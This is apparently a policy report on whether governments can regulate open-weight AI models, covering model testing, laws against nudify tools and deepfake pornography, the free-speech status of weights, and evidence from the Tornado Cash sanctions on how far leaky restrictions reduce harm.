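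Amodei pointed out that a ban on Chinese models would protect American companies from competition. His own proposals could too. If testers found that a closed model helped with hacking, its developer could still release it with a filter. The developer of an open model could not rely on that filter, because users could remove it. The test would therefore stop more open models than closed ones. That would favor Anthropic, but the difference in risk is real, and Sacks does not refute it with his argument about motives.

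*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) also supports mandatory testing, with access to the American market depending on the result. This would treat Kimi K3 like Claude and avoid banning a safe model because of where it was made. The British and American institutes have already shown they can test a Chinese model before its weights are public. They found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading closed models at hacking, which was a reason not to rush into a ban in July.

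The result might have been different for GLM-5.3 a few weeks later. If it had failed an American test, officials could have kept it off American hosts and out of government contracts, but Zhipu could still have published it from China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks Beijing might agree to testing for biological weapons because it would be in China's interest.

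## Can rules on deployers and users work when the model is free to download?

Once weights are public, a government can still punish people for what they do with them. The best test so far is software that makes fake sexual images of real people or of children. Much of it runs on free models, and alarm about it has produced laws in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Apple, Google and Elon Musk's xAI restricted such software within weeks or months of public criticism. But websites offering it still had about 40 million visitors a month in early 2026, and nobody has shown that any law reduced that traffic.

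### From a free model to a paid website

A "nudify" tool turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or pornographic image. Operators typically build these tools on general-purpose open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). Users can also adapt such a model to reproduce one person's face or body with a LoRA, a small add-on file trained on a few photographs that can be shared separately from the model.

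Most customers instead upload a picture to a website and pay as little as $1 for the result. The website's operator is a deployer, a business that builds a model into a product. The operator may get the model for free, but it still needs visitors, a server and a way to collect money, all of which other companies supply.

### What the new laws forbid

| Measure | Who must obey | Status by early December 2026 |
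|---|---|---|
| British ban on creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without consent | Users | In force since February 6, 2026 |
| British ban on making or supplying nudify tools | Makers and suppliers | In force since June 29, 2026 |
| British ban on making, possessing or supplying generators of child abuse images | Everyone | Passed in April 2026, with no start date by late August |
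| British duty to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report | Platforms | Passed in April 2026 |
| EU ban on AI systems that make such images of adults or children | Developers and deployers | Applies since December 2, 2026 |
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images without consent, and platforms that must remove them | Publication ban since May 2025, removal duty since May 2026 |

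The British law on child abuse images comes closest to banning weights. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a person could get up to five years in prison for possessing a "thing" made or adapted to create such images. "Thing" includes programs and electronic information, so it would cover a LoRA or a fine-tuned model. However, the government's factsheet on the Act says that the offense will not criminalize AI developers. The offense is aimed at offenders who retrain ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and who sometimes sell the results. Someone with an unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion would not break the law until they used it to make something illegal.

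The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* treats nudify tools more leniently. It bans making and supplying them, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison, but doesn't ban possessing them. Courts must ask whether a reasonable person would think the accused was supplying the tool for that use, so a line about consent on the website probably wouldn't protect a supplier. A supplier has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable steps to prevent nonconsensual images.

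Both offenses exempt a host that stores a user's file without knowing what it is, as long as the host removes it promptly after finding out. A host's knowledge therefore matters much more than it does in American copyright law since *Cox*. For acts committed abroad, the offenses apply mainly to British nationals and companies. This is a serious gap because most of the market is foreign. The ten most popular nudify websites had 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026, only about 3.1 million of them from Britain.

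The European ban shows how quickly alarm can change a law. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Governments and the European Parliament added it the following spring, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had flooded X with sexual images of women. The ban covers systems that companies offer to make such images or offer without reasonable safety measures (Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026)). Violations carry the AI Act's highest fines, up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide revenue.

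"Reasonable" is hard to define for an image model that anyone can download. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists the safeguards from the law's preamble, including filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and checking prompts and outputs with classifiers. But people who run the model themselves can leave out the classifiers and remove much of the rest by fine-tuning.

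### How Grok stopped

In late December 2025, X users began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress or humiliate the women. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 428,000 posts between November and the end of March that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Most appeared in the two weeks up to January 11. After a public outcry, xAI limited access to paying users on January 9 and added safeguards against undressing on January 14. Requests fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, and Grok appeared to have stopped fulfilling them.

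No regulator had ruled against xAI by then. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened its investigation only on January 12, and the European Commission followed on January 26. The British government did act quickly to restrict users. On January 15 a minister signed the Ministry of Justice's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026). Three weeks later, the regulations brought into force an offense that Parliament had passed the year before. Bad publicity and the threat of penalties were apparently enough to make xAI act. Fading news coverage may partly explain the fall in requests, but it can't explain why Grok began refusing them.

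xAI could make this change for everyone because Grok is a hosted service. The safeguards did nothing about images that already existed, some of which were still on X in late March, and they didn't affect anyone running an open-weight image model.

### App stores, advertisers and payment companies

Apple and Google both prohibit nudify apps, but in March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found such apps in their stores using common search terms. By June the same searches found none, though this doesn't show how many of the apps survived under less obvious names. Most of the institute's evidence concerns websites, which don't need an app store.

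Advertising has been harder to clean up. Meta announced a crackdown in June 2025, but the institute found more than 600 identical advertisements for nudify tools that British users of Facebook and Instagram could have seen between April and July that year, some of them before the announcement. According to *Exposing nudifier and undress apps*, a collection of Indicator's own reporting, the publication's work led to the removal of thousands of advertisements and helped persuade Meta to sue a company behind a network of nudify tools.

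Even a complete advertising ban might not reduce visits by much. Display advertisements brought the ten most popular sites only 2.7% of their visits, and social media another 3.6%. Search engines brought 25%, so removing the sites from search results would probably reduce visits more. More than half of the visits came from people who went directly to the sites. Some of those people must have first found the sites through an advertisement or a search, so these shares understate how much the operators depend on other companies.

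Payment companies may have power over websites because a business that can't collect money will usually close, but some sites collect it indirectly. The institute detected Square on 39 of the 181 websites it identified, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20, but didn't check whether those payments worked. When it examined 28 sites more closely, it found card payments that passed through cryptocurrency companies, which makes them harder for a card network to recognize. At least four sites accepted Telegram Stars, an in-app currency that people buy through Apple or Google. One large site recruited people to take customers' money through their personal payment accounts.

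These workarounds show that operators can survive losing a card processor, but they may still lose customers. Someone who wants one picture for a dollar may give up if they have to pay in cryptocurrency. Nobody seems to have measured how many customers give up for this reason.

### Sites that share models

Many people get models and add-ons from Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for image models. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes an early case in which Hugging Face acted without a legal order. In 2022 a YouTuber trained a language model on posts from 4chan, a message board known for extremism, and uploaded it. Hugging Face's chief executive first suggested leaving the model up and disabling its demonstration page, but staff eventually blocked all access to it. Gorwa and Veale note that a model is harder to judge than a picture because it is also a tool, and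 people can build something harmful from one that looks innocent.

A LoRA of a named actress is easier to judge. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports that researchers have found nearly 35,000 publicly available models that reproduce real people's likenesses, most of them on sharing sites. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) mentions that Civitai also turned to cryptocurrency after its mainstream payment processor withdrew. In July 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. That is far fewer than 35,000, but users could have moved others elsewhere.

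### Did the total fall?

In the most careful study, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examine two events in spring 2025. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on April 28, which made its enactment almost certain. Within a week, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake pornography of real people, closed after a service provider cut it off. The researchers followed three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025 and used activity in each site's other pornographic categories to estimate how much fake pornography people would have posted without the two events.

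Posting rose above that estimate on all three sites and stayed there. On one site, the rise began before either the law or the closure. The researchers found no evidence that the sites were taking material down. They conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites.

That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. They measured sites that MrDeepfakes' users might have moved to, so the total could have fallen even while those sites grew. AI tools were also improving rapidly, which would increase fake pornography but not the ordinary pornography they used for comparison. And platforms had until May 2026 to set up the removal process the act requires. The study does show that news of a criminal law wasn't enough to deter people on these sites, although publicity alone seems to have deterred French music pirates.

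Traffic figures are only a rough guide to the size of the market. In 2023 the research company Graphika found that 34 providers had more than 24 million visitors in one month. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 40.1 million visitors a month to the 181 websites it studied between December 2025 and March 2026. The later study counted more than five times as many sites, so its higher total doesn't prove that the market grew by two thirds. Both totals also count a person who visits three sites three times.

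Lawsuits have closed some nudifier sites. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 sites in August 2024 and had sued the operators of 22 tools by February 2026 (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 sites in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* and found that some had shut down but the industry as a whole had adapted. The same group often runs several sites with shared hosting and similar branding, so it can easily replace a closed site with one under another name. However, a successful case against one group could also close several sites at once.

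British rules have had little visible effect on small foreign operators. Since July 2025, websites with pornography have had to check the ages of British visitors. On April 1, 2026, 163 of the 181 nudify sites were accessible from Britain, and only two of those checked visitors' ages.

AI-generated images of child abuse are still increasing. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images and works to remove them, identified 6,310 in the first half of 2026, more than the 4,512 it identified in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The counts depend partly on where the charity's analysts look. They also can't show whether Britain's ban on generators works, because it hadn't taken effect, but making or possessing the images was already a crime there.

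### Private use at home

The case of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, shows how police can discover private use. Prosecutors say he installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that let it depict genitals, and made hundreds of sexual images of children who don't exist. No company could see him do this. Investigators found him because Meta, which owns Instagram, reported messages in October 2023 in which he allegedly sent some of the images to a minor.

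A federal appeals court ruled on August 25 that the Constitution protected Steven Anderegg's private possession of AI child abuse images at home (Lee, 2026, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*). He still faces charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending them to a minor. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) argues that the ruling could not stand in Britain, because British law makes no exception for possession at home. But banning possession at home doesn't help the police find out what is on a person's laptop.

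The usual detection method also works less well on new images. Platforms compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and British border officers can now make a suspect unlock a phone so they can scan it for known files, which takes about 15 seconds. The scan will miss a newly generated image because nobody has added it to the database yet.

Police catch some offenders, and courts punish them. TRT Haber's *İngiltere'de yapay zekayla çocuk istismarına verilen 2 yıllık cezaya Londra Polisi tepki* reports that a British man who had used pictures of children and women to make sexual AI images received two years and four months in prison, and that London's police called the sentence disappointing. A few prosecutions can't show what share of offenders the police find, especially among people who never send an image to anyone.

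### Employers, lenders and anonymous attackers

Rules on use should work much better against an employer, a bank or a hospital. Each has a known address, assets and a reputation, and usually keeps records. Many need a license. The people they harm often know whom to sue, even if they don't know that AI was involved. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a US government lawsuit over hiring software that automatically rejected older applicants. Age discrimination law applied because of what the company did to applicants, so it would also have applied if the software had used a free model from China.

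The main difficulty with these deployers is proof. A rejected applicant can't easily tell whether a model was biased, and an employer may not know either. Rules can require testing, records and human review before anyone is harmed, as the EU's AI Act does for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Public alarm about Grok led lawmakers to ban nudify tools within months, but the same law delayed the high-risk duties, which address less shocking harms, from August 2026 to December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Medical devices and other regulated products have until August 2028.

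Companies that host models can also watch their customers' accounts and payments for signs of misuse, which is why Truth on the Market recommends that policy focus on these companies. But they can't see what people do with models they run on their own hardware.

A person planning a cyberattack or a biological attack has no reason to advertise, accept payments or keep customers, so the methods that hinder a nudify business don't apply. The attacker may also be in another country and have nothing worth suing for. Criminal law can cover some preparation, as the British offense of possessing an image generator does. British law also bans making or supplying hacking tools for use in a crime. But a general-purpose model that writes good code isn't a hacking tool just because a criminal downloads it. Police would usually need evidence of what the person intended, such as messages to an accomplice,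 and someone working alone may leave none until the attack begins.

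## Is publishing weights protected speech?

Police often catch a lone attacker only after the attack, so a government may want to ban the publication of dangerous weights. In the United States, a developer could challenge such a ban under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Whether weights count as speech is still unclear. In cases about other kinds of code, judges have paid increasing attention to what the code does, and that trend favors the government. Even so, a ban on publishing or downloading weights would invite a serious challenge, unlike limits on chips or government purchases.

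### Prior restraint, content and function

A prior restraint is an order or licensing rule that stops people from publishing something, rather than punishing them afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints on speech are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would harm national security.

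Penalties after publication are a poor substitute for blocking it when the material can't be withdrawn. In 1979, a federal judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He thought the harm from wrongly allowing it might be irreversible. About six months later, a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case.

Courts also ask why the government wants to restrict something. If officials object to its content, meaning its ideas or subject, judges apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and the least restrictive means available. If officials object to something else, such as the noise of a loudspeaker, judges apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important reason and a restriction that burdens speech no more than necessary. A ban on publishing models that criticize the president would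 face strict scrutiny. A ban on models that can break into computer networks might face only intermediate scrutiny, because officials would object to the models' function. If weights are not speech, almost any rational reason is enough.

### Encryption code in court

Daniel Bernstein, one of the two academics who challenged the encryption export rules, was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to publish the source code and, at first, the paper describing it. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him two to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely and to check one another's work. It held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint because officials could delay publication indefinitely without clear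 criteria.

The ruling covered only human-readable source code, and the majority expressed no opinion on the object code that a computer runs. The dissenting judge considered even source code a tool for building encryption.

The ruling soon lost its legal force. On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. According to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, Bernstein argued in 2002 that the new rules were still a prior restraint, but he never got another appeals court ruling. Other judges have cited the withdrawn opinion anyway, and it inspired the slogan "code is speech". The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thinks the slogan exaggerates the opinion, which he takes to mean only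 that being code does not stop something from being speech (*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, 2024).

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Officials let him export a printed book chapter containing such code, but not the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges compared it to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people can't. However, they left a lower court to decide whether the export rules survived intermediate scrutiny.

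### Code that unlocks DVDs

In 1999 Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. Film studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law that bans distributing such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that both source code and object code can be speech when one programmer shares them with another. But it ruled against Corley, upholding the ban under intermediate scrutiny because the ban concerned the program's ability to make a computer unlock a disc, regardless of what the code might also teach a reader.

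*Corley* is the most useful of these older cases for a government that wants to restrict weights, because the publisher lost even though the court treated his code as speech. The court also rejected the idea that a program becomes expression just because a person has to start it.

### The New Jersey gun files

In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, decided on February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit rejected the argument that all computer code is protected expression. Defense Distributed, the group behind the Liberator pistol, had made that argument against a 2018 New Jersey law. The law makes it a crime to give digital instructions for printing a gun to anyone in the state who is not a licensed manufacturer.

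The Third Circuit held that a publisher must show that the particular use of code being restricted communicates ideas. Courts should consider the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. Code that only performs a function gets no First Amendment protection. The court also rejected the comparison with a musical score, because a written score can't carry out a task by itself. It found navigation charts a closer match, since they contain information but other courts have treated them as products, like a compass.

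The decision leaves open whether gun files are speech. Defense Distributed had listed many types of file without explaining what each contained or how people used it, and it turned down a chance to add those details. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the decision as helpful to technology companies because the judges confirmed that some code is protected.

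In April the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case, leaving in place its ruling upholding New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files (Knapp, 2026). Defense Distributed (2026) said in an August petition to the Supreme Court that appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. It has a point, because the Sixth Circuit protected source code on the ground that programmers can use it to communicate, while the Third Circuit requires evidence that someone is using it that way.

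### Are weights more like a book or a machine?

Rozenshtein makes the best case that weights are functional. No person wrote them, even a skilled engineer can't read and understand them, and nearly everyone who downloads them wants to run the model. A ban on publishing weights could also leave the developer free to publish its research paper and source code, so it would restrict less than the rules Bernstein challenged.

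Researchers learn from weights, but Rozenshtein argues, using an analogy from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, that this doesn't make distributing them speech. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but distributing padlocks isn't speech, because otherwise the First Amendment would cover almost every object.

By contrast, the lawyer Michel Paradis argued in Lawfare in 2024 that language models have a strong claim to protection because of what they are made of and how developers make them. They differ from other software, he said, because they are models of "pure speech". Developers choose the training text and train the model to prefer some answers to others, much as an editor shapes a magazine. In 2024 the Supreme Court recognized that social media companies can express themselves by selecting and arranging other people's posts.

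Some releases clearly carry a message. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. It named the model R1 1776. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would apply if someone distributed weights to make a political point, though he thinks the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

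The functional argument is stronger for an ordinary release. The comparison with an editor mostly concerns what a model writes, and a company can offer that output through a hosted service without publishing the weights. The research argument is closer to Bernstein's, since scientists use published weights to check one another's claims. But the Third Circuit's test depends on how people use the code, and scientists and thieves can use the same file. A judge might protect private sharing among researchers but allow a ban on posting the weights publicly.

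The functional argument also depends on the kind of danger. A model that breaks into a network acts on a computer, much like Corley's program, and the Third Circuit said that laws against distributing destructive viruses are not automatically unconstitutional. A model that explains how to make a biological weapon causes harm only if a person understands the explanation and follows it, so a ban based on that ability looks more like a ban on content. Such a ban might still survive a constitutional challenge. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train foreign terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of settling disputes.

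Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* predicts that courts will uphold limits on creating or distributing models with hazardous abilities, partly because they have upheld limits on source code, which is far more expressive than weights. This is probably right for a narrow rule based on test results, but it is less convincing for a ban on all models from China, since most of them have no abilities that American models lack.

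### Are a model's answers speech?

Even if weights are not speech, restricting them could make it harder for people to speak or to receive information. In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects a model's output and that most current proposals, such as bans on AI companions for minors, would fail strict scrutiny. Peter Salib, a law professor, disagrees. He sees no protected speaker behind the output, because a model can produce ideas that neither its developer nor its user has thought of. He accepts that people have some protection, though weaker, when the government regulates the tools they use to speak or listen, such as loudspeakers.

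Rozenshtein also thinks that a rule on weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model. He answers this concern by arguing that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. Hosted models are enough for someone who wants help with an essay, but they would not have helped Hugging Face after the July break-in.

### The restrictions most at risk

| Restriction | Risk from a speech challenge | Main reason |
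|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing weights, or a license before publication | High | It is a prior restraint if weights are speech |
| Ban on downloading or possessing weights | High | It covers researchers and curious people as well as attackers |
| Order to a site to remove weights | High | Officials choose which files the public may have |
| Required safety plans and reports | Moderate | The government makes a company speak |
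| Shutdown of a hosted model | Moderate | Users lose a tool for writing and finding information |
| Laws against hacking or fraud | Low | Prosecutors punish what a person did, whatever tool they used |
| Government purchasing rules | Low | The government can choose what it buys |
| Limits on chips and data centers | Low | They apply to hardware, whatever a model might say |

These ratings are estimates, since courts have tested few of the measures on AI. Purchasing rules would become riskier if Congress punished suppliers for using a Chinese model in unrelated private work. Requiring safety reports may carry more legal risk than readers expect, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California as an early test of whether states can require AI companies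 to disclose information.

Senator Hawley's proposed ban on Chinese models would also raise a First Amendment problem because Americans have a right to receive foreign ideas, even though Moonshot has no First Amendment rights in China. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

The government would cite the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision to uphold a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The justices accepted that China might collect data on TikTok's 170 million American users. That concern would support restrictions on Moonshot's own hosted service, but a copy of Kimi K3 on an American company's servers doesn't need to send anything to China.

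The government faces other legal problems besides speech. Thorlin (2026) finds in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

### A license with speech safeguards

Congress could write a law that does not depend on whether courts treat publishing weights as protected speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) agrees that the status of weights under the First Amendment is unclear, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections regardless.

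The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state law that required cinemas to get a board's approval before showing a film. The justices held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time, and that to keep a film off the screen it must go to court and prove its case. The court must also rule promptly. Other decisions require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse permits to people they dislike. When a permit requirement doesn't depend on the content of the speech, clear standards and a real chance of court review may be enough.

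Under these standards, a law on releasing weights would state which test results justify a refusal, and it might give officials 30 days to run the tests. To block a release for longer, they would have to persuade a judge. The Senate draft of September 2026 fell short of this because it left it to the developer to appeal. The government's secret testing framework would also fail if officials used it to license publication.

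Under Vagle's approach, a judge may need weeks to weigh classified evidence about a model's abilities. The weights stay private in the meantime, so the delay does the government little harm, but the developer loses sales and perhaps its lead over competitors. Clear standards and independent judges would make it harder for a president to favor friendly companies, which is a good reason to have them even if weights turn out not to be speech.

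### European law

European judges can largely avoid the argument over whether weights are speech. The European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but lets governments restrict it by law when necessary for purposes such as national security or preventing crime. Courts ask whether a restriction is proportionate to its purpose. The EU's charter of rights uses a similar test and also protects scientific research and the freedom to run a business. A developer could therefore challenge a recall ordered under the AI Act without proving that its weights express anything.

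The European Convention on Human Rights doesn't forbid prior restraints, but judges examine them very carefully. In the 1980s Britain obtained court orders that stopped newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1991 that the orders were justified until the book came out in the United States in July 1987, but not afterwards, because its contents were no longer secret. A European government trying to ban a model would likewise have a much stronger case before the weights were public.

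## Is a restriction that leaks still worth having?

A restriction that leaks can still keep most people from using something that a few can always get, although the European judges in the *Spycatcher* case saw no good reason to suppress a book whose contents were no longer secret. American sanctions on Tornado Cash, a tool for hiding cryptocurrency payments, cut its use by about 70% even though no one could switch it off. How much such a reduction helps depends on how much harm the remaining users do. For the worst dangers of AI, where a handful of people could do most of the damage, a leaky rule is useful mainly because it gives defenders time.

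### Why a rule needn't stop everyone

Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, argued in his 1999 book *Code* that a regulation can be effective enough without being perfect. If a rule makes something harder or less appealing, fewer people will do it, even if anyone sufficiently motivated still can. Lessig argued that prices, social disapproval and the design of software can discourage people as well as fines, and that a government can influence each of them.

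Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu explained in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) that a government often can't reach a foreign website, but it can put pressure on the local companies that people use to find and pay for it, such as internet providers, search engines and card companies. In 1998 Peter Swire, a privacy lawyer, had expected internet law to work on "elephants" but to be hard to enforce against "mice". Elephants are large organizations, such as banks, that can't hide from regulators and have a lot to lose. Mice are small, numerous operators who can close one website and open another before a court acts.

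Goldsmith and Wu's approach lets a government hinder some small operators indirectly, through the large companies that many of them need to bring in customers or collect payments. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home doesn't need those services.

China's censorship relies heavily on leaky rules. In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts describes how the government often makes information inconvenient to find without making it unavailable. A page loads slowly, a search result is missing, or a site opens only with a VPN. Most people don't bother to look further, and those who do tend to be richer, better educated and more interested in politics.

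Friction works less well when people notice it. China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. William Hobbs and Roberts found that many users responded by getting VPNs, which also gave them access to sites that China had blocked for years. A ban on an AI model that millions of people already use could likewise lead them to learn how to evade restrictions.

Research on crime suggests that harsh penalties won't make up for weak enforcement. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist, concluded in a 2013 review that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of punishment. A person who downloads a file for making a gun in New South Wales could face 14 years in prison, but is unlikely to be caught if they tell nobody. A company that offers a banned model to the public is far more likely to be caught, so even a moderate fine may be enough to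 deter it.

### Sanctions on code that no one could switch off

Tornado Cash is the closest thing to a measured test of these ideas on software that its makers could not withdraw. It ran mainly on Ethereum, a blockchain, or public ledger of payments, where anyone can follow money from one account to the next. Tornado Cash made this harder by mixing people's money together.

A user deposited a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, into a shared pool and kept a secret code. Later, the user proved mathematically to the program that they held a valid code, without revealing which deposit it belonged to, and withdrew 1 ether to a new account. If the pool held 1,000 deposits, an observer had a one in 1,000 chance of guessing which one was the user's.

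The pools were programs stored on the blockchain. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to change them. After that, nobody could alter or remove the pools, just as no developer can recall published weights.

On August 8, 2022, the U.S. Treasury (2022) sanctioned Tornado Cash. It said people had used the tool to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group. The sanctions barred Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash. Its main websites went offline, and some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked transactions involving its accounts. Tornado Cash's pools kept working for anyone who could reach them with other software.

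*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared weekly averages on Ethereum from January 2020 until the sanctions with those from the sanctions until December 2023.

| Weekly average | Before the sanctions | After the sanctions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
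| Accounts depositing for the first time | 297 | 70 | −76% |

The drop was sudden, so the sanctions almost certainly caused most of it. In *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) of the University of Zurich found similar falls on two other blockchains with weaker ties to the United States. But they had no unaffected mixer for comparison and could not see where users went instead. Some probably switched to a rival mixer, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022). The total amount of mixing therefore probably fell by less than the table suggests.

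The two main studies differ on how much money stayed in the pools after the sanctions, which matters because a fuller pool hides its users better. Brownworth and colleagues found that the three smaller Ethereum pools held more on average after the sanctions than before, while the largest held less. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the four pools together started with more than 200,000 ether, lost over two thirds of it within 18 months and never recovered. But their own counts of deposits and withdrawals imply that about 148,000 ether remained in June 2025. Brownworth and colleagues' account is therefore probably more accurate, and the people who kept using Tornado Cash could still hide their payments fairly well.

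Tornado Cash kept running even after most intermediaries refused its transactions. Ethereum groups transactions into blocks, and specialists called builders choose the contents of most of them. For a year, many large builders kept accepting Tornado Cash transactions, perhaps because users were challenging the sanctions in court. After a federal judge upheld the sanctions in August 2023, builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped accepting the transactions, by Brownworth and colleagues' count. Nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that were still processed went through one builder with about a tenth of the market. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so users had to wait an average of about two minutes for that builder's next block. One willing host could similarly keep an AI model available.

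Neither study could distinguish criminals from other users. In March 2024, the blockchain analysis company Elliptic reported that the Lazarus Group was using Tornado Cash again, after American authorities had seized Sinbad, a mixer the group had used in the meantime. The sanctions didn't stop the hackers who had most alarmed officials, though they seem to have inconvenienced them.

Money launderers need other people's deposits to hide among, which made these sanctions more effective because each lawful user who left made the tool less useful to the criminals who stayed. But an AI model such as Kimi K3 works just as well for one user as for a million, so sanctions on it could drive away nearly all its ordinary users and leave an attacker with the same abilities as before.

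### The court ruling and the developers

Six users of Tornado Cash challenged the sanctions and won on appeal on November 26, 2024. The 1977 sanctions law lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person or country has an interest. The Fifth Circuit held in *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024) that the unchangeable pools were not property because no one could own or control them. The judges called the government's concern about money laundering legitimate but said that Congress would have to update the law.

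A company that wanted to keep using a sanctioned developer's weights might try the same argument, but it would be weaker for Kimi K3 because Moonshot claims rights over the model through its license.

On March 21, 2025, the Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash, citing "novel legal and policy issues" (WorldECR, *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge*, 2025). One individual stayed on the list, according to a notice from OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office (2025). Cristodaro and colleagues found little sign of recovery by June, but three months is a short time, and one of the developers was still awaiting trial.

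Prosecutors could find the people who wrote the code even though the government could not remove it. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and violating sanctions. These cases did not affect the existing pools, but they may make other programmers hesitate before releasing something similar. Prosecutors could find an AI developer with offices and investors even more easily.

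### Who does the harm?

The Tornado Cash figures count transactions, not harm, and a rule can reduce one much more than the other. Suppose that 1,000 people would misuse a model. Of these, 990 are casual users and 10 are determined. A rule deters 70% of the casual users but only 5% of the determined ones. All these numbers are invented. The share of harm that the rule prevents is:

(harm by casual users × 0.70 + harm by determined users × 0.05) ÷ total harm

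| Units of harm | If every user causes 1 unit | If each determined user causes 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 1,000 | 10,990 |
| Prevented among casual users | 693 | 693 |
| Prevented among determined users, on average | 0.5 | 500 |
| Remaining | 306.5 | 9,797 |
| Reduction | 69% | 11% |

The number of people misusing the model falls by 69% in both columns, but almost nine tenths of the harm remains in the right-hand column. An official who counted downloads or visits would report the same success in both cases.

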